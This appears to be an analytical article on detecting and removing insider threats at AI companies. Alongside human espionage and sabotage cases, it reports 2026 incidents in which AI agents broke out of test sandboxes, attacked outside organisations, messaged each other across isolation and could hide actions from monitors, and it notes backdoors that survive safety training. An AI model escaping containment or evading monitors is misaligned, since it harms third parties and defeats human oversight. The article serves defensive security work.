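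Google logged file transfers to outside storage services and compared where employees logged in with where they used their badges. Software and human analysts regularly reviewed these records for signs of malicious activity. Prosecutors say Ding copied the files in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection.

The volume of copying might not have looked unusual either. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice later raised the figure to more than 1,000. Over almost a year, that averages about three files a day, which is few for an engineer whose job involves reading technical documents.

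Since 2018, Google had also used Facade, a system that looks for employees who open files far from their own work. But Ding had permission to read about the chips and software he worked on. A monitor of outgoing data had a better chance of catching him, because the suspicious part was where the files went.

That kind of monitoring did work in December 2023. Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December, and a Google investigator questioned him six days later. He said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google apparently did not look for them then, although its logs went back far enough to show them.

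Three weeks later, on about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. This prompted staff to search his network history, where they found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. They also watched footage from the building's entrance and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on days when he was in China. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

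The three weeks seem to have mattered. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises trial evidence that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. If so, he did it after the investigator had questioned him, and a search of his old logs on 8 December would have uncovered the earlier uploads before the download.

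Periodic screening would have done little to expose Ding. With checks every five years, his first after joining would have been due in spring 2024, after he had left. Searches of American arrest and debt records would probably have missed his company, which was registered in Shanghai. A yearly search for employees' outside businesses might have found it, since Ding was openly raising money from investors, but only if the search included Chinese sources.

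A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned part of the conviction on 20 August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he overturned the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stand. Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

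Ding therefore remains convicted of stealing trade secrets, but no longer of spying. The account of how Google caught him comes mostly from the indictment, which contains what prosecutors alleged before the trial. The jury did not have to decide whether Google should have noticed sooner.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a small recorder behind the television in a San Francisco conference room, where executives held leadership meetings and briefed government officials. They found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that investigators believed someone had put it there around 28 September.

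OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the listening device and identify the employee who had planted it. The company's cameras also helped. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* describes footage of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025, near the conference room on nearly a dozen occasions in September, though he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera at first, so OpenAI installed one. On 5 October it allegedly recorded him checking behind the television, and later that day security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

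FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the discovery. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) made the case public four days later.

A physical search found the recorder, and the AI models then helped OpenAI find a suspect. OpenAI hasn't explained in detail how much the models contributed beyond the camera footage. It called the device sophisticated and designed to evade detection, but the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* cites the criminal complaint, according to which the same model was on sale at Amazon for $24. Both descriptions could be accurate if most of the sophistication was in the software.

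At first the detection lag seemed to be only two days. OpenAI had recovered no files from the device's memory card, so Alfozan might have obtained nothing. But in a court filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also reported a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company.

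Antena 3 reports that Alfozan made more than 160 hours of recordings with a device he had installed in a conference room. A single recorder installed on 28 September could have recorded at most 48 hours in two days. If Antena 3's figure is right, either a recorder was there earlier or Alfozan used more than one. If one was there earlier, OpenAI's room checks may have missed it, or there may have been no checks that month, and the alleged lag grows from two days to as much as four weeks.

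The allegations against Alfozan have not gone to trial. The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), although its headline presents the allegations as fact. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he is an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions and no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

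A US judge refused bail on 19 October to a Saudi engineer suspected of spying on OpenAI because he might flee, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reported his release on 25 November.

### Alfozan's searches in the company's AI tool

The clearest warning may have been in OpenAI's own systems. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where company leaders met outside partners. He also allegedly asked repeatedly about OpenAI's dealings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and about a visit by Saudi officials on 9 September. Investigators say he had access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

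The public record doesn't show whether any of this raised an alert at the time. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention one, and neither do the accounts of the complaint in the Los Angeles Times and The Korea Times. An alert may have gone off without the company or prosecutors mentioning it. But if one had led to the search of the room, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, since it presented the case as a success for its security programme.

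An alert would have been hard to interpret, because engineers look up meeting rooms every day. Antena 3 reports that the Saudi communications minister joined a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September, so Alfozan had an ordinary reason to ask about Saudi visitors. He was also OpenAI's only Saudi employee. A rule that flagged staff for showing interest in their home country's officials would have flagged him, along with many harmless colleagues from other countries.

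Combining signals might have worked better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a company's 5,000 staff ask unusual questions about executives' meetings in a given month, and 2% spend time near executive rooms without having a meeting there. Each signal alone would flag 100 people. If the two are unrelated among harmless staff, only about two harmless people would have both. In practice there would be more, because assistants and event organisers do both for work, but an analyst could recognise most of them from their job titles. OpenAI had the tool's records and some camera footage, but investigators combined them only after security staff found the recorder.

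### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

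OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week after the attack ended. Nine days is a short lag compared with Google's 19 months in the Ding case, but agents can do a great deal in that time. The 30-minute reviews that OpenAI described in March covered its employees' coding agents, but the July agents were working in a test, and OpenAI announced only later that it monitored tests too. This suggests that the July agents were outside the best-monitored part of its systems, though a monitor could also have flagged them without anyone acting in time.

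On 26 August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them.

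The investigators could count all these messages because records of them survived. A conspiracy among 700 employees would leave far less written evidence. But 70,000 messages are too many for people to read as they arrive, since reading them at one minute each would take almost 1,200 hours. An automated check for any contact between agents that should have been isolated would have been simpler than judging what they said, because even the first message would have been a breach.

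Without Hugging Face's disclosure, the lag might have been longer. A company that relies on victims to report its agents' misconduct will hear mostly about attacks that victims notice. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff. A small business might never have discovered the intrusion or known which AI company to contact.

### Medicare, Anthropic and Google

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. OpenAI learned of this only in August, between 44 and 74 days later.

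The 18 June incident was the earlier of the two but came to light later. The Hugging Face investigation may have led OpenAI to search its older records, as Google searched Ding's after learning about his start-up, though the dates alone can't confirm this. If so, the 18 June incident might still be unknown had Hugging Face not noticed anything.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had caused incidents during tests since April. According to the Anadolu Agency, Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations because the tests were set up incorrectly. The public learned of the first incident between three and four months after it happened. Anthropic might have discovered it in July and announced it almost at once, or discovered it in April and spent the rest of the time investigating, which would mean that monitoring worked but disclosure was slow.

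The uncertainty is greater for Google, which confirmed in September that it had an incident in May. Google could have known about the incident within minutes, so the delay before the public heard about it is a poor guide to the quality of its monitoring.

Companies could make it clearer how each incident came to light by publishing three dates: when it began, when a monitor or person first flagged it, and when someone responsible understood what had happened. The last two dates often differ. On 8 December 2023, for instance, Google knew that Ding had uploaded some files, but not yet that he had been doing so since 2022.

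### Absent, unread or too slow

Monitoring can fail because it doesn't cover the place where harm happens, nobody reads what it collects, or the response comes too late. Most of the detailed cases involve more than one of these failures.

The main failure in the Ding case was that nobody read the relevant logs. Google had recorded the early uploads, and staff found them soon after they searched his history, so collecting more data would have added little. A rule that any confirmed breach triggers a search of the person's past activity would have shortened the delay by three weeks. It would not have prevented the 19 months of delay before the first alert, which came in December 2023. To catch him in 2022, Google would have needed a better way to recognise confidential material leaving its network.

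In the Alfozan case, OpenAI had no camera inside the room, but it had footage from nearby cameras and records of his questions to the internal tool. The lack of a camera may have been deliberate, since executives might not want security staff to watch their meetings. More frequent searches for hidden devices would protect the room without recording anyone. If staff searched every week and found every device, a device would remain for three and a half days on average, compared with about two weeks if they searched every month.

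In the Hugging Face case, the response was too slow, and the monitoring may also have been incomplete. In the Medicare case, the lag of at least six weeks means the response was not prompt, but it is unclear from the dates whether OpenAI had an alert that no one read or had no alert at all.

These cases also suggest that first reports can understate the size of an incident. The number of files Ding allegedly took doubled between the two indictments, and the alleged period of recording at OpenAI grew from a possible two days to most of a month. Investigators start with whatever someone noticed first, which is often the latest or clumsiest part of a longer series of actions. A company that bases its defences on the first account may therefore prepare for a smaller problem than the one it had.

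### Security inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI staff had worried about security for years before anyone found the recorder. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in an investigation carried by NDTV, that staff had raised concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

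Three people cited in the investigation said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep the model being tested away from real systems. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and the company did not always check the changes. The investigation does not claim that this caused the Hugging Face break-in, but a modified sandbox that nobody has checked is an obvious place for an agent to escape.

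OpenAI denies that it neglected security. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and foreign states. She said its recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive research documents, some of which it used to keep on GitHub and Slack. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced further work on internal security.

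Outsiders can't settle this disagreement. The five sources were anonymous, and employees who worry about security are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than satisfied colleagues are. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to reassure people, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Both sides could be right, because the sources mostly describe past practice, while much of OpenAI's reply concerns recent improvements.

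Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Security work does slow research, because engineers have to wait for permissions and can't easily see each other's projects. But if a rival gets a company's methods, the company loses some of the lead it accepted weaker security to gain.

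Outsiders have also got in by using employees' accounts. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They said this gave them access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contact details and basic account records.

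An intrusion like the Hacktron case is hard to detect with software that compares each user with their own past behaviour, because the intruder starts with a real employee's permissions and history. The employee may also notice nothing to report. Both companies heard from people who wanted credit for the discovery, or at least didn't want to hide it, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have stayed quiet.

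### Training and new security staff

OpenAI has a security team with experience of insider risk. According to Mint, the team trains staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case someone has recruited a cleaner to spy. These precautions mostly protect against outsiders and would not have stopped an employee who brought a recorder into the room.

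The companies have also brought in former senior American intelligence officials. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Such advisers know how foreign intelligence services recruit people, which most software engineers do not. But board members and advisers do not read alerts, and Christopher Falkenberg, who runs a risk-management firm, says companies want to hire more experienced specialists than there are.

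Executives may be the hardest insiders to monitor. Aernout Reijmer, who used to run security at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimates, without having counted, that 90% of the companies he knows ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive. Security staff who depend on an executive for their budget will find it hard to question that executive's friendships. A company could let them take such concerns to a board member instead.

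### The cases nobody has found

After Alfozan's arrest, the security consultant Randy Watt told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Mint) that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That estimate would mean that companies catch about one in seven malicious insiders, or 14%. In Google's test of Facade, the system found three or four of 15 volunteer attackers, or 20% to 27%.

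Watt gave no evidence for his number, and his firm sells security assessments. No one can calculate p from the Alfozan case either, because one arrest could mean that OpenAI had one hostile insider and caught him, or that it had ten and caught one. The Facade test is more informative because Google knew how many attackers there were, but the volunteers had only two weeks and were not really stealing.

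Known cases also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose companies discover half of all thefts after one month and half after ten years. The average delay would be about five years. But a company that had been worth spying on for only four years would have discovered none of the slow cases, so every theft in its records would have taken one month to discover. ChatGPT launched four years ago, in late 2022. Ames, Hanssen and Montes each spied on the US government for at least nine years, so a comparable spy who joined an AI company when ChatGPT launched could easily still be working there.

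The sample also over-represents serious offences with strong evidence, because prosecutors tend to choose those cases and their charges become public. An employer that finds an engineer taking files to a new job may prefer to dismiss him quietly or sue. Mint mentions a lawsuit by xAI against an engineer who left for OpenAI, and one between Apple and OpenAI over claims that departing employees took confidential files. Such disputes may be far more common than espionage, but they attract less attention, and a company that prepared only for foreign spies would overlook them.

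No one has compiled a comparable set of cases in which innocent employees showed the same warning signs. Other engineers have surely uploaded their own work to personal accounts before leaving, or asked an AI tool which meeting room a minister would use. Without knowing how many have done so, nobody can tell from the Ding and Alfozan cases how often a person who does these things is a thief.

Companies can do better with AI agents because they can keep complete logs and search them again. They can estimate how many harmful sessions there were by having two teams search the same old sessions separately, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose the first team finds 20 harmful sessions, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's cases, so it probably found about half of all cases, which puts the total at about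 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five have not been found.

The estimate is too low if some harmful sessions are harder than others for both teams to recognise. Two monitors built on related models would tend to miss the same sessions, and their close agreement would make the search look more complete than it was. A company would get a better estimate by pairing an AI monitor with people who read a random sample of sessions without seeing the monitor's results. But harmful sessions are so rare that the sample would have to be very large or drawn mainly from agents with access to sensitive systems.

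## What removal achieves after an incident

Dismissing an engineer or shutting down an agent can take minutes, but it deals with only part of an incident. A full removal has five steps, and each leaves something it cannot undo:

| Step | For a person | For an AI agent | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the activity | Suspend the person from work | End the session, and others that may share the fault | Harm already done |
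| Revoke credentials | Close accounts, cancel badges, change shared passwords | Cancel the agent's keys and permissions | The theft of other people's passwords and keys |
| Search | Check logs and work devices | Check logs and every outside system the agent reached | Memory, and copies the company can't reach |
| Repair | Restore files | Remove planted code, then roll back or retrain the model | Disclosure of secrets |
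| Decide on return | Reinstate, reassign or dismiss | Restart, restrict or retire | Doubt about whether the cause has gone |

The order matters. A company that restores its files before it has closed every account may lose them again.

### The Akhter brothers

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for Opexus, a contractor in Washington, D.C. that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government and private computers and had served prison sentences. At that time Sohaib had also tried to hide a device inside a wall at the State Department to intercept wireless traffic, but he broke it. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Opexus later admitted its background checks had not gone deep enough.

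On 18 February 2025, Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* says the company did so because it had discovered Sohaib's conviction. Information Age's *Double trouble* instead links the dismissal to a password that Sohaib had looked up for Muneeb 17 days earlier. The password belonged to someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency whose complaints portal Opexus ran.

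Opexus closed Sohaib's account during the meeting but overlooked Muneeb's. Within six minutes, Muneeb had locked other users out of a database and begun deleting it. He deleted about 96 databases in all, including records of federal investigations and freedom of information requests. He also asked an AI chatbot how to clear the system logs. Information Age reports that the episode lasted 56 minutes, while the Justice Department says it lasted several hours.

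Closing Muneeb's account in time would probably have saved the databases, but it would not have dealt with everything he had taken. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* summarises an allegation that he transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords to a computer he controlled. Those passwords would have kept working after Opexus locked him out, until somebody changed them. Sims reports that he also took 1,805 EEOC files and tax information on more than 450 people after the dismissal. Restoring deleted files from a backup would not make that stolen information secret again.

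Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day, but told the judge during the hearing that he was not pleading guilty by choice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia still allowed prosecutors to use his signed statement of facts at trial (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, for which he faces up to 21 years in prison.

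Muneeb has since written letters by hand to try to withdraw his plea, according to Sims. The Justice Department had scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September, but its page on the case, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026. News outlets do not appear to have reported a sentence for either brother.

The case is partly a failure of screening, since a check before hiring should have found the convictions. It is also unusually clear evidence about revocation, because Opexus closed one person's account but accidentally left open the account of a similar person, who used it almost immediately.

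### Dismissal as a trigger for sabotage

In 2005 the US Secret Service and CERT at Carnegie Mellon published a study of 49 cases of insider sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002. About 59% of the saboteurs were former employees or contractors when they attacked. The most common trigger was losing a job, in nearly half of the cases. Most of the saboteurs used someone else's account, a shared account or a hidden one they had created, so closing the account in their own name would not have been enough.

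The study could include only attacks that someone had noticed and traced to an insider. Victims notice a deleted database sooner than a copied one, and the study excluded people who stole information without sabotaging anything. It also predates most cloud storage and remote work. Most importantly, it had no comparison group of dismissed administrators who never attacked. The 59% figure therefore describes saboteurs and cannot show how likely a dismissed employee is to become one.

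An employer can close former employees' accounts without estimating how likely they are to retaliate, because nobody who has left the company still needs access. Predicting which employees will retaliate would produce many false alarms. For someone who posed no threat, losing access after leaving is a small harm compared with being wrongly suspended.

Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) notes that American employers often cut off access before telling staff they have been fired, so some people find out when they can't log in. It describes the practice as neither generous nor humane, but acknowledges the security reason for it. Remaining staff may also become less willing to admit to a problem if they have seen colleagues dismissed this way. An employer can instead close accounts during the conversation, as Opexus tried to do, but it then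 needs a complete list of accounts and someone other than the manager holding the meeting to work through it. Ordinary resignations are a good chance to check that the list is complete.

Temporary removal on health grounds needs the same speed, but the employee should hear at once that it is not a dismissal.

### Copied files and remembered methods

Google lost control of the files that Linwei Ding uploaded to a personal account. It could close his work account and ask him to sign a statement that he had deleted everything, but it could not search the personal account. Police can seize devices, and a court can order someone to return or destroy files, but neither can prove that no other copy exists.

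Stolen model weights are the worst case. An AI company can cut off a customer who misuses a model running on the company's own computers, but Delaney and colleagues point out that copying the weights takes the model out of the developer's control entirely. The new holder can train away its safeguards, misuse it on a large scale, or use it for further AI research. The developer would also lose control if an agent copied its own weights elsewhere, because shutting down the original would leave the copy running.

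A dismissed researcher also keeps whatever she remembers. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, so she could join a rival the following week. Trade-secret law forbids her to use her old company's secrets, but it is hard to prove where an idea came from, especially if several laboratories were working towards it.

Removal stops a person from learning anything new, which matters more in AI than in slower-moving fields. If algorithms keep improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, methods the person remembers from 16 months ago will need about four times as much computing power as current ones for the same results. Their knowledge of which experiments failed might stay useful for longer.

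### Stopping, withdrawing and retraining an agent

Ending one agent's session leaves every other copy of the model running. The cause of the incident determines how many copies the company should stop. If the agent obeyed a malicious instruction in a document, the company needs to find the other sessions that read the document. If a test environment had an open route to the internet, any capable model there might use it, so swapping the model would achieve little. If the fault is in the model's weights, every copy has it.

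Investigators will rarely know the cause in the first few minutes. A cautious company would therefore suspend every session with similar access, then restart them in groups as it rules causes out. Suspending 1,000 employees because one had misbehaved would be drastic, but agents lose no wages, and most of their tasks can wait a few hours. The company should still rehearse the shutdown, since people who have never shut down 1,000 agents may hesitate to do so after a single alert.

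Withdrawing a whole model removes all of its copies but leaves in place the method that produced it. Anthropic accidentally rewarded and penalized the written reasoning of three models, so withdrawing one would have left two others with the same history. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the new model had its own reporting problems.

A company can also roll back to a version of the model that it saved earlier in training. This undoes only what the model learned after that point, so the company has to work out when the fault arose. If training then continues with the same tasks and rewards, the fault may come back. Retraining the model to behave differently may not remove the fault. In the "sleeper agents" experiments, hidden behaviour survived safety training, so a retrained model that passes its tests may have lost the fault or may have learned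 when not to show it.

The withdrawn model may already have influenced its successors. Delaney and colleagues warn that a rogue person or model could corrupt the data, training tasks or tests used for later models, and that the effects could compound and be hard to detect. Suppose a model wrote 5% of the examples used to train the next one. The company can remove those examples and train again if it labelled them; otherwise it has to check every example or trust them all. A log of everything a model contributed to later models is easy to keep but almost impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

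Shutting down an agent also doesn't remove what it has placed or learned elsewhere. Malicious code from a supply-chain attack keeps running on other people's computers, and a message that tricked someone stays in their inbox. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, a Russian-language report, says that OpenAI agents gathering data from US government websites went beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site. Ending the agents' sessions would not cancel the keys. Only the organisations that issued the keys could cancel them, after someone told them the keys had been found.

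OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing past sessions in July. This number does not measure how serious the incidents were, and some may have been trivial, but it suggests that much of the repair work falls to organisations that never chose to use the agents.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most advanced models in 2026:

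| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a test |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access, and a second pause begins |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training and internal use |
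| 23 October | OpenAI publishes an account of its repairs |

The August pause applied only to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and expand its monitoring.

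OpenAI also had a reason to pause that was separate from the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI might have slowed down even if its agents had never broken into Hugging Face. The company said that it "incurred great cost" in making the changes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

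In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, so both of OpenAI's pauses have ended. The models now train without internet access, in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world".

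In a post on 31 August, a month after it disclosed its own models' break-ins, Anthropic said that it had also halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators that summer and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It is less clear when Anthropic lifted each restriction, or whether the outside tests have fully resumed.

### Whether September was a recurrence

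The September incident would prove that the August repairs failed if the same weakness had caused both incidents, but the similarity between them is general. Each involved a powerful model, an environment meant to contain it and a gap in that environment, a description that would fit many accidents.

In July, hundreds of agents in a cybersecurity test worked together to attack another company, whereas in September a model in a training run used a configuration error, and its access was limited. OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack to its own agents, but it began the second pause on the day of the September incident. This faster response suggests that the extra monitoring did some good, even though the extra isolation had not prevented the escape.

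OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments, and the results are the strongest evidence of a shared cause. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the set-up of OpenAI's own services. They used these to break out of their sandboxes, move between systems and connect to the real internet. They could also pass messages between environments that OpenAI meant to keep separate, as the July agents had done when they exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The August repairs had therefore either missed some of these channels or left room for new ones.

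OpenAI gives a more favourable account, saying it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February without realising that it was a security risk, and had not released a new version. OpenAI could hardly have been expected to know about the risk in August. Even if a company repairs every flaw it knows about, agents could escape again through one it hasn't found.

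The September incident looks like a repeat of the same general problem, probably through a different security hole. If the same hole had stayed open, OpenAI would need to check its repairs more carefully. If there are many holes and better models keep finding them, OpenAI also needs to reduce what an escaped agent can reach.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI models, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

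A quiet period after a restart is also weak evidence that the repairs worked. The July and September incidents began about ten weeks apart. If such incidents happened at random once every ten weeks on average, OpenAI would have about a 42% chance of getting through the two months after 1 October without one, even if its repairs had achieved nothing. It would need roughly 60 weeks without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had at least halved. By then it would be training different models, so the decision to restart has to rest mainly on attacks that testers stage.

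### Limiting access beforehand

Limiting insiders' access beforehand would prevent much of the harm that removal cannot undo. RAND's 2024 report on model weights recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and authorising fewer people to access them.

Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is a threat, and that threats occur independently. If 1,000 people can copy the weights, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is a threat. If only 50 can, the chance falls to about 5%. To reduce the risk as much by monitoring all 1,000, the company would have to stop about 95% of thefts before the thief finished copying. In Google's test, Facade found three or four of 15 volunteers in two weeks.

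The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of limiting access. Foreign intelligence services would concentrate on the 50 people with access, which might make each of them more likely to become a threat. If their individual risk were ten times higher, the chance of at least one threat among them would be about 39%. That is still lower than the 63% for 1,000 people, and the company could protect 50 people much better.

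Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action limits even those who need access. If Opexus had required a second administrator to approve database deletions, Muneeb's forgotten account would have been far less dangerous. But while both brothers worked there, each might have approved the other's request. So the approver should come from another team, and the requester should not be able to choose the approver.

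Short-lived permissions expire unless someone renews them. An engineer who needs the weights for two hours a week would have access for about 1% of the week instead of all of it. Such permissions also reduce the harm from forgotten accounts, though only if they expire soon enough. A permission lasting one working day would not have stopped someone who started deleting databases within six minutes.

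*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends these ideas to AI agents, drawing on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. Detailed permission rules for AI agents ranked third in importance, and hardware that protects weights and other sensitive material during use ranked fourth. Personnel vetting was also proposed but did not rank in the top ten for importance. Incident response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that the experts did not see prevention as a substitute for removal.

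These rankings are opinions rather than measurements. Some authors work for companies that sell security tests or tools for monitoring agents, and could profit if others follow the advice. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

#### The cost in speed

Access limits slow down people who are doing nothing wrong. Suppose 200 engineers each ask for sensitive access three times a day, and a colleague takes five minutes to check each request. The checks would take 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time staff, and the engineers would also lose time waiting. Tired approvers might start to accept requests without reading them, and the company would have the delay without much of the protection. Agents make this worse because they can send far more requests than people.

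Taking agents offline also has drawbacks. A model trained without access to the live internet has to use copies of websites and services, which somebody must build and keep up to date. If the copies are poor, the model may work less well for customers or learn to recognise artificial environments. A company that believes a rival is only weeks behind will find these drawbacks hard to accept.

How much an approval requirement slows work depends on which actions the company applies it to. Few engineers need to copy a full set of weights, so strict approval for that one action would delay hardly anyone. Requiring approval every time someone opened a document could almost stop research.

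#### Limits without monitoring

Supporters of monitoring reply that a limit is useful only while it works, and that nobody will know it has failed unless someone is watching. In September, OpenAI's research model was not supposed to have internet access. The configuration error made that restriction ineffective, and the restriction could not have alerted anyone to the failure.

The main reason to take this reply seriously is that an agent can try many times. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past a restriction on each independent attempt. If nobody is watching and it tries 10,000 times, it will almost certainly succeed. If a monitor stops it after 20 attempts, its chance of success is about 2%. The combination can work well even if neither the restriction nor the monitor is very good, provided that the agent can't also hide its attempts. METR and Redwood's finding shows that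 agents can sometimes hide them.

Monitoring also covers the people who must have access despite any limits. Somebody must be able to move the weights, grant permissions and repair the system. Cutting that group to one person would be a mistake, as San Francisco learned in 2008 when its network engineer Terry Childs refused to hand over the passwords to the city's network.

Limits on access in turn make monitoring more manageable. Among the 50 people who can reach the weights, a check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless people would flag only about one person every two rounds. Each flag would be no more believable than before, but analysts would have time to investigate every one properly before deciding whether anyone should lose access.
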